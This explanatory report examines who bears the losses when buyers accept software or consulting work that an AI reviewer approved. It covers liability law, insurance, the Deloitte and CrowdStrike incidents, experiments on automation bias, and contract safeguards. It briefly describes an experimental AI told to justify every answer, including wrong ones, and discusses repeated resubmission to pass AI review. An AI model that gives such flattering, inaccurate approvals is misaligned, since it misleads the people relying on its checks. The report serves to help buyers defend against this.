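In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd*, a software error led the council to overestimate the number of people who would pay a local tax, so it set the tax too low. The supplier relied on a £100,000 cap on its liability. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance, and in 1996 the Court of Appeal upheld that finding. Such a cap can therefore fail, but a buyer who relies on this has to go to court and may lose.

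A liability cap can also fail if the supplier was dishonest, because English law does not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud. A contractor who knows that a change failed AI review nine times before passing, but says it passed the first time, takes a much larger legal risk than one who truthfully reports a mistaken approval.

### The cost to the example company

Suppose each undetected defect costs the example company $50,000 in lost business and repairs, and the contract caps the contractor's liability at a refund of the $2,000 fee. The company then bears $48,000 of each loss, or 96%. The table applies these invented costs to the number of remaining defects calculated earlier.

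| Who checks the changes | Undetected defects a month | Total loss | Contractor refunds | Company bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 4.8 | $240,000 | $9,600 | $230,400 |
| AI, then an engineer with reduced attention | 4.1 | $205,000 | $8,200 | $196,800 |
| AI alone | 12 | $600,000 | $24,000 | $576,000 |

If the company replaces its engineer with the AI reviewer, its unrecovered loss rises by $345,600 a month, while the contractor's refunds rise by only $14,400. These figures understate the company's loss because they assume that it discovers every defect, proves the breach and claims in time.

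Dropping the human check might still save money if each defect cost little. Suppose it saves the company $50,000 a month. It lets through 7.2 more defects than the engineer working alone, so the company comes out ahead only if the unrecovered loss per defect is below about $6,900, and here the loss is seven times that. At the earlier price of $200 an inspection, dropping the check on 100 changes would save only $20,000, and the threshold would fall to about $2,800.

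The company could also reach the $6,900 threshold by recovering more from the contractor, but the refund would have to rise from $2,000 to about $43,100 per defect. A contractor who charges $2,000 for a change is unlikely to accept that.

An average loss per defect can obscure how rare and large the actual losses are. Suppose 99 in 100 undetected defects cost nothing and the other one costs $5 million. The average is still $50,000. If the company relies on the AI alone for six months, 72 defects get through, and the expected loss is $3.6 million. But there is about a 48% chance that none of the 72 is the expensive kind. In that case the company would have saved $300,000 without a loss, and a manager could easily conclude that the human check had been unnecessary.

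### What the AI vendor and insurers will pay

The AI reviewer's vendor is rarely a good source of compensation. Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025, for example, provide the service "as is" and make customers responsible for deciding where a person should review its output. They generally limit each side's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months. At $5 a review and 100 reviews a month, this cap would be $6,000 for the year, less than an eighth of the loss from one defect in the example.

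If the contractor ran the AI reviewer, the company may have no contract with the reviewer's vendor. English law sometimes allows a claim against someone who carelessly gives wrong information, but a disclaimer can defeat it. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable report about a client. The House of Lords held that the bank was not liable because it had given the report "without responsibility". People wrote the bank's report, so the case is only a rough guide to an approval that software generates.

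Insurance may not cover the loss either. Professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions insurance, can cover a supplier whose careless work causes a client financial loss. In 2025, the US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an absolute AI exclusion for this and some other kinds of policy, covering claims that arise from any actual or alleged use of AI. Under such wording, an insurer might refuse to pay for a defect that a person introduced, on the grounds that the supplier had relied on an AI reviewer to find it.

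Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced narrower exclusions for January 2026. They remove cover for harm that arises from generative AI. Insurers can choose whether to add them to general liability policies, which mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The exclusions matter less to a buyer whose loss is purely financial, because general liability insurance often wouldn't cover that loss anyway.

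Other insurers have begun to sell cover for the same risk. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began to back a policy from the start-up Armilla that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Such a policy could help if an AI reviewer's detection rate fell from 60% to 30% after an update. It would be less useful for losses from the 12 defects a month that the reviewer misses when it performs as expected.

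An exclusion in the contractor's policy also affects the buyer, because even if a court struck down the $2,000 cap, a small contractor without coverage might be unable to pay a $5 million claim.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It will seldom help a business that accepted defective software, because only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation under it.

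The Directive also covers only certain kinds of harm. People can claim for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for professional purposes, and for the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. The Directive does not cover the example company's losses from wrong invoices, because they are purely financial. Nor does it cover a consultant's false conclusion, because it does not treat information as a product.

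The Directive may instead add to the losses of a company that sells products containing a contractor's code. Suppose the company makes heating controllers, and a defect in the contractor's code starts a fire in a customer's home. The customer can claim against the company as the manufacturer, and an AI reviewer's approval is not in itself a defence. The company also cannot limit this liability through its terms of sale.

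The customer whose house burnt down may also be able to claim directly against the contractor as the maker of a defective component, and the $2,000 cap would not apply to that claim. If the customer claims only against the company, the cap may limit what the company can recover from the contractor. The contractor could therefore owe more to a customer it has no contract with than to the company that paid for the code.

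Customers still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, can presume that the product was defective. A company that kept its AI review records might have to disclose them, including any feedback its engineers ignored.

### Three defects that reached the buyer

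Two consulting reports and a software update illustrate who bears these losses in practice. There is no evidence that the buyer in any of these cases accepted the work because an AI reviewer had approved it.

| Question | Deloitte's federal report | Deloitte's Western Australian report | CrowdStrike's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for checking? | Deloitte | Deloitte, which used AI for proofreading | CrowdStrike, which used an automated validator |
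| Who relied on the work? | A federal department | The state government | CrowdStrike's customers |
| Who found the defect? | An academic | Online critics, then journalists | Customers whose computers crashed |
| Who paid? | Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment | The state demanded the whole fee back | Mostly the customers |

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, to review the system behind automated welfare penalties and give independent advice on whether it worked as intended. Deloitte delivered a statement of assurance in June 2025 and its final report in July.

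According to letters in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI*, the department learnt of the errors from a journalist on 22 August. A welfare academic had found that the report cited books and an article that did not appear to exist. *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story published by Castanet, identifies the academic as Chris Rudge of the University of Sydney and reports that he counted up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge considered the quotation more serious than the false references because the department was relying on the report for advice about its legal compliance.

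The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code. Deloitte later disclosed that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. In its letter to Deloitte, the department complained that nobody had told it this when the errors came to light. The letters concern the use of AI in writing the report and do not mention an AI reviewer.

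The department asked for its final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, arguing that the payment depended on a report that met professional standards. Deloitte agreed to repay the instalment, about 22% of the A$440,000 contract. It also corrected the report after an internal review under its chief risk officer, but maintained that the findings and recommendations were unaffected. According to a press report copied in RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), the new version deleted more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes.

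The refund did not depend on the harm the errors caused the department, such as lost staff time and damage to its reputation. Deloitte's letters carried a notice that a scheme under Australia's professional standards laws limits the firm's liability. The department asked for only part of the fee back, so the dispute did not test that limit.

A similar problem arose a year later in Western Australia, where the state government paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study of a plan to merge three universities. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* that Deloitte disclosed in the study using generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. Proofreading is a form of review, so this case is closer to AI review than the federal one. But Deloitte's disclosure did not say that AI had approved the study, and Stanciuc does not suggest that the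 disclosure influenced the government's decision to accept it.

Critics first pointed out made-up references in the study in October 2026, starting with a Reddit post. Deloitte called the errors minor, and the government told it to correct the study. Guardian Australia then found wrong sums in the appendix, one of which gave the total of two costs as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. The government said it had been told that the errors did not change the study's modelling or findings.

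An error of A$260 million in a cost estimate does not itself lose anyone that amount, but it could become expensive if a government chose a merger because of it. A full refund would still be only A$166,000.

The state had a stronger sanction than the refund. Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors* reports that it suspended Deloitte for three months from two lists of approved suppliers, which barred the firm from most of its government work. Deloitte had not repaid the fee when the government announced the suspension, which Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026) covered on 25 November. A government that buys a lot of consulting can threaten a supplier with a loss much larger than one fee. The example company probably can't do that to a contractor with many other clients.

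The largest losses came from a defect that an automated check had passed. On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update for its Windows security software. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers. Many crashed repeatedly and needed manual repair.

The update contained rules for detecting attacks. CrowdStrike's *Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, explains that the rules had 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules had not caused crashes because they accepted anything in the last field. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so the software tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed.

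CrowdStrike's Content Validator, a program that checked updates before release, passed the faulty rule. Both the validator and the rule were built on the wrong assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so the validator missed the error. An AI reviewer may miss errors in the same way when it checks code written by the same model.

CrowdStrike wrote in its *Preliminary Post Incident Review* that it had released the update based on a March test of this type of rule, earlier releases that had worked, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". The validator was a conventional program, not an AI reviewer, and the review does not show that any particular employee became less attentive. Still, it is direct evidence from a supplier that confidence in an automated check contributed to the release of a defect.

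Customers had no chance to inspect the update because CrowdStrike delivered this kind of content automatically. A buyer may be in much the same position if an AI reviewer's approval triggers installation before anyone reads the change. CrowdStrike later began releasing such updates in stages and gave customers more control over when to install them.

The insurance analysis company Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, put its loss at more than $500 million. A lawyer for CrowdStrike responded that the contract capped any liability to Delta in the single-digit millions.

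Delta sued in Georgia in October 2024, and in May 2025 a judge allowed most of its claims to proceed, including one for gross negligence. That claim could determine who bears most of the loss, because Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence. To win it, Delta must prove much more than the validator's failure to catch a defect.

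## How can a buyer use AI review and still catch what it misses?

A buyer can have people judge the work before they see the AI's verdict, show them evidence instead of a verdict, and reserve their time for the changes that could do the most damage. Experiments support the first two measures, though none involved a buyer accepting work. The evidence for the third comes mainly from companies describing their own systems. Contract terms can reduce the buyer's loss when a defect still gets through, but their effect on AI-reviewed work is largely untested.

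### Judging the work before seeing the AI's verdict

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they follow an AI. In the online experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting alternative. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

In some versions of the task, people saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. In three others, they had to click a button to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or decide first and then see it, with the option to change their answer. The researchers call these three designs cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick, automatic response. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

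| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing, which made people decide first, wait, or click before they saw the AI's suggestion, recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing a wrong suggestion immediately. Deciding first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking, so the experiment is stronger evidence for interrupting people than for having them decide first. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design less tended to do better when the AI was wrong. A company that asks its engineers which review tool they prefer may therefore choose one that makes them less careful.

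*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared people who saw an AI's assessment before making their own judgment with people who saw it afterward. In two experiments, participants read witness statements and judged whether defendants were guilty. In the first, which had 150 participants, a fictitious AI assessed two defendants correctly and the third wrongly. Half of the participants confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment, and the other half gave their own judgment first. Across the two experiments, wrong assessments reduced accuracy more when people saw them before judging. Participants in the first experiment each saw only one wrong assessment and did not have to be legal professionals.

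People who make a judgment before seeing the AI's may also ignore good advice. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction. They seldom changed their answers, perhaps because they knew the program was right only 68% of the time. This is less of a problem in code review, where an engineer can look at the line the AI flagged.

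The stricter version of this safeguard is to hide the AI's result until the engineer has finished. In the double-inspection experiments described earlier, second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors only when they could see the first inspector's marks. Cymek also cites a study of mammograms in which hiding the first radiologist's result slightly improved detection but also slightly increased false alarms.

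At the example company, the engineer would inspect each change and record any defects before opening the AI's review. If this kept the engineer as attentive as someone working alone, 1.9 defects a month would remain instead of 4.1. The engineer would have to read all 100 changes, which at $200 each costs $5,000 more than reading only the 75 the AI approves. The company may also have to run the AI later. Anthropic's Code Review, for example, starts when someone opens a pull request, often before the engineer has read the change.

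### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

An AI explanation can lead people to check answers faster but miss more errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about wildlife conservation. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages most relevant to each answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation of the answer.

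The researchers told the third group that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it seemed correct. In fact, they had instructed that AI to justify every answer, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. Its explanations therefore resembled those of a lenient AI reviewer.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) | Right answers accepted (estimate) |
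|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 74% | 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 64.7% | 81% | 84% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 86.5% | 40% | 98% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. The study itself reports that people with AI explanations were significantly worse at detecting wrong answers than either other group.

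A manager could easily have missed this problem. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because people given explanations accepted nearly all the right answers. All three groups were also about equally confident in their judgments.

People who saw the passages accepted too few answers, especially when an answer combined information from several parts of the article. In a software company, the same caution would mean more time investigating sound changes but fewer accepted defects.

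People who saw passages caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who saw explanations. Neither group could open the article, so the comparison doesn't show how well explanations work when readers can check them against it. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so professional reviewers may be harder to persuade.

A buyer could apply the result by asking an AI tool to put each contract requirement next to the code and test meant to meet it, without judging whether they do. An engineer checking the invoicing software would then see the customer's discount rule beside the calculation. This would not catch a requirement missing from the list, and no experiment described here tested it on software.

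A buyer can also have the tool ask the engineer questions. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which people became better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answers. It also notes that people tend to give lower ratings to tools that make them deliberate more, as in the experiment with meals.

### Reserving human review for risky changes

Meta and Anthropic both let some low-risk software changes through without human approval. This comes from the companies' own published accounts, which cover internal work, not purchases from a supplier.

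Meta's system is called RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, explain that the company built it because people could not keep up. In a year, the number of changes per developer had risen by 51%, and the average change had doubled in length. When an AI tool writes a change, RADAR usually handles it in five steps:

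1. **Check the source.** The AI tool works from a set of instructions called a runbook. A runbook qualifies only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people seldom reverted or rejected them. RADAR also limits how many of its changes can merge each day.
2. **Exclude sensitive code.** Open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law and code that needs additional reviews all go to people.
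3. **Score the risk.** A machine-learning model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. The change must normally rank among the safest 20%, or the safest 50% if its runbook has a strong record.
4. **Read the code.** An AI reviewer sorts the edits into safe and risky categories. It accepts the change only if every edit is safe and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
5. **Wait.** The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

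Changes written by people face a stricter default limit, which allows only the safest 5%. Those that pass can go live before a human reviews them, and RADAR can waive that review for changes that meet further conditions.

RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. Meta reports that developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and that they caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects the changes least likely to cause trouble, so its rates would probably be lower even if the AI reviewer added nothing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not a causal estimate. A fairer test would send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers.

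The paper also gives little evidence on how far a company can loosen the rules. Meta raised one risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but the paper doesn't give separate incident rates for the two periods. It also reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by over 330%, which can't be right as written because a time can't fall by more than 100%.

In *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), Anthropic describes a similar approach for Claude Code, its AI coding tool. AI agents test and review most changes before a person looks at them. Separate automated reviews then look for bugs and security problems, and any unresolved finding blocks the merge. Finally, a classifier determines how many people must approve the change.

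The Japanese trade site @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術* summarises Anthropic's risk levels for code changes. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and features that only employees can use, need no human approval if they pass the automated checks. Ordinary product changes need one person's approval, and changes to the riskiest code need two. A second classifier can add another human reviewer even when the risk level does not require one. New features usually go to Anthropic's employees first, and the team can switch them off quickly.

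Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert fell by over 40%. The team also changed its tools, and the mix of its work may have changed, so the fall doesn't show that removing human approvals was safe. The team has no automatic way to tighten approvals when reverts or incidents rise. According to @IT, its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

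The team's experience also shows how one clean AI review can miss problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. About 59% of the code the reviewer kept flagging had been there since the first round, so the reviewer was still finding old problems many rounds later.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises customers' teams to require approval from a person responsible for the code.

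A buyer has fewer ways to recover from a mistake than these companies do. The companies can often undo a change quickly, and they have detailed records of which kinds of change caused trouble. They also bear the consequences of their own defects, whereas a supplier that labels a change as low-risk may not.

The risk labels matter a great deal, as an invented split of the example company's 75 approved changes shows. Suppose 25 changes are high-risk and contain 10 defects that would cost $10,000 each, while the other 50 contain 2 defects that would cost $500 each. A careful inspection costs $200 and catches 84% of defects. The table also shows the result if two of the $10,000 defects are in changes wrongly labelled low-risk.

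| Approved changes inspected | Monthly cost, labels right | Monthly cost, two expensive defects mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | $101,000 | $101,000 |
| High-risk only | $22,000 | $38,800 |
| All | $31,200 | $31,200 |

Inspecting only the changes labeled high-risk costs the least if the labels are right, but two labeling mistakes make it cost more than inspecting everything. The company should therefore set the risk rules itself and inspect some of the changes labeled low-risk to find out how often the labels are wrong.

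### Accountability and training

People check a machine more carefully when they know they will have to answer for their accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. In another experiment by Skitka, telling students to verify every instruction did not reduce omission errors.

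Paying for accuracy may have a similar effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people were more likely to override wrong AI advice when they had money at stake. But the money only partly restored their willingness to admit uncertainty. In one comparison, people with AI advice declined to answer 1% of the time without stakes and 7% of the time with them, compared with 35% when they had neither advice nor stakes. A sign-off form could help by letting an engineer record that they could not tell whether a change was correct, instead of only approving or rejecting it.

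Seeing a machine fail can also make people check its output more. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make wrong diagnoses in training checked more of the relevant information before accepting later ones, although this did not eliminate errors. The experiment was small and tested wrong advice, so it is weaker evidence about defects that a machine misses.

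Before its engineers start using the AI reviewer, a buyer could train them with its own records by having them inspect past changes that the reviewer approved and that later failed. The training would take each engineer a few hours, but its effect might fade if the reviewer then seemed reliable for months.

### Planted defects and sample checks

An engineer can be accountable for missed defects only if the company has a way of finding them. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake threats into X-ray images of baggage. Cymek explains that screeners then see threats more often, which should help them notice the real ones.

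The example company could plant known defects in copies of approved changes and record how many the engineer finds. If the engineer found 13 out of 20, the estimated detection rate would be 65%, but with so few defects the true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 82%. The planted defects should resemble those the AI misses, such as missing requirements, because obvious mistakes would make the engineer look more careful than they are. Someone also has to make sure no planted defect reaches the product.

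The company could learn about real defects by having a second engineer inspect a random sample of approved changes without seeing earlier reviews. Checking 20 of the 75 would cost $4,000 a month and find about 2.7 of the 12 defects, if that engineer caught 84% of those in the sample. A sample this small is a poor replacement for full inspection, but it can reveal a serious problem, since the chance of finding none of the 12 defects would be only about 4%. If only 3 of the 75 changes were defective, the chance of finding none would be about 46%, so one clean month is weak evidence that the approvals are reliable.

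The contractor should not choose the sample or know it in advance. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly under rules that included surprise remeasurements, although those rules also changed who chose and paid the auditors.

### Contract terms

Contract terms can give the buyer more information, more time and a stronger claim. The table shows one possible set of terms for the example company, which pays $2,000 per change. The figures are starting points for negotiation, not industry standards.

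| Subject | Possible term | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The contractor provides the review's scope, instructions, settings and findings for every run | Narrow reviews and repeated attempts to pass |
| Choice of reviewer | The company chooses the AI reviewer and runs it on the delivered version | Lenient settings chosen by the contractor |
| Sample check | The company may inspect any approved change and withhold the fee if it is defective | Defects that the AI missed |
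| Defect notice | The company has 12 months to report a defect after delivery | Defects that appear late |
| Retained payment | The company holds back 10% of each fee for six months | A contractor that delays repairs |
| Liability cap | The cap rises to $25,000 for defects in invoicing or security | Losses far above the fee |

The contract should also state that an AI approval is not acceptance and does not start a deadline for rejecting the work. To avoid the dispute over unread feedback described earlier, it could treat the company as knowing about a defect only once an employee knows, not when the defect merely appears in an AI tool's report. The contractor will probably want an exception for a company that deliberately ignores those reports.

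A buyer could deter contractors from resubmitting defective work by withholding the fee when the sample check finds a defect. In the earlier example, resubmitting a defective change instead of fixing it saved the contractor about $487, and being caught cost it $1,000. The sample check has a 22% chance of finding the defect, so the expected penalty is only about $220. If the contractor also loses the $2,000 fee, the expected penalty rises to about $670, and fixing the defect becomes cheaper.

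The retained payment is more useful for getting the contractor to make repairs than for compensating the company. If the company buys 100 changes a month, it will hold up to $120,000 at a time, but 4.1 undetected defects at $50,000 each would cost it $205,000 in a single month. The contractor also has to wait six months for that money and may raise its price.

A higher liability cap could be even more expensive. If it applied to all 4.1 defects, the contractor might owe $102,500 a month, just over half of its fees, so the suggested term covers only invoicing and security. The company could also ask for a higher cap on defects in any change where the contractor concealed failed reviews. Before paying more for either promise, it should check that the contractor's insurance does not exclude losses involving AI.

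Government procurement terms and guidance already cover some of this, mainly disclosure. Under model clauses from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, suppliers tell a government buyer about their use of AI and get the buyer's approval. UK procurement guidance gives public bodies optional questions to ask suppliers about their use of AI. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget asked federal agencies in a 2025 memorandum to consider whether to require suppliers to disclose using AI to perform a contract. Such general disclosure might not reveal that a change failed nine AI reviews before it passed.

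The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI go further, with terms on records, human oversight and audits. But they are written for buying an AI system, so a public body would have to adapt them for work that an AI has reviewed. None of these documents combines a buyer-chosen reviewer, sample checks of approved work, a retained payment and a higher cap.

Ordinary government contracts can protect buyers from some of the defects that AI review misses. A long-standing US federal clause for fixed-price supplies makes acceptance final except in cases such as fraud or latent defects, meaning defects that a reasonable inspection would not have found. An agency could use the latent-defect exception for a well-hidden security flaw, but the exception might not cover a missing discount that anyone who read the change would have noticed.
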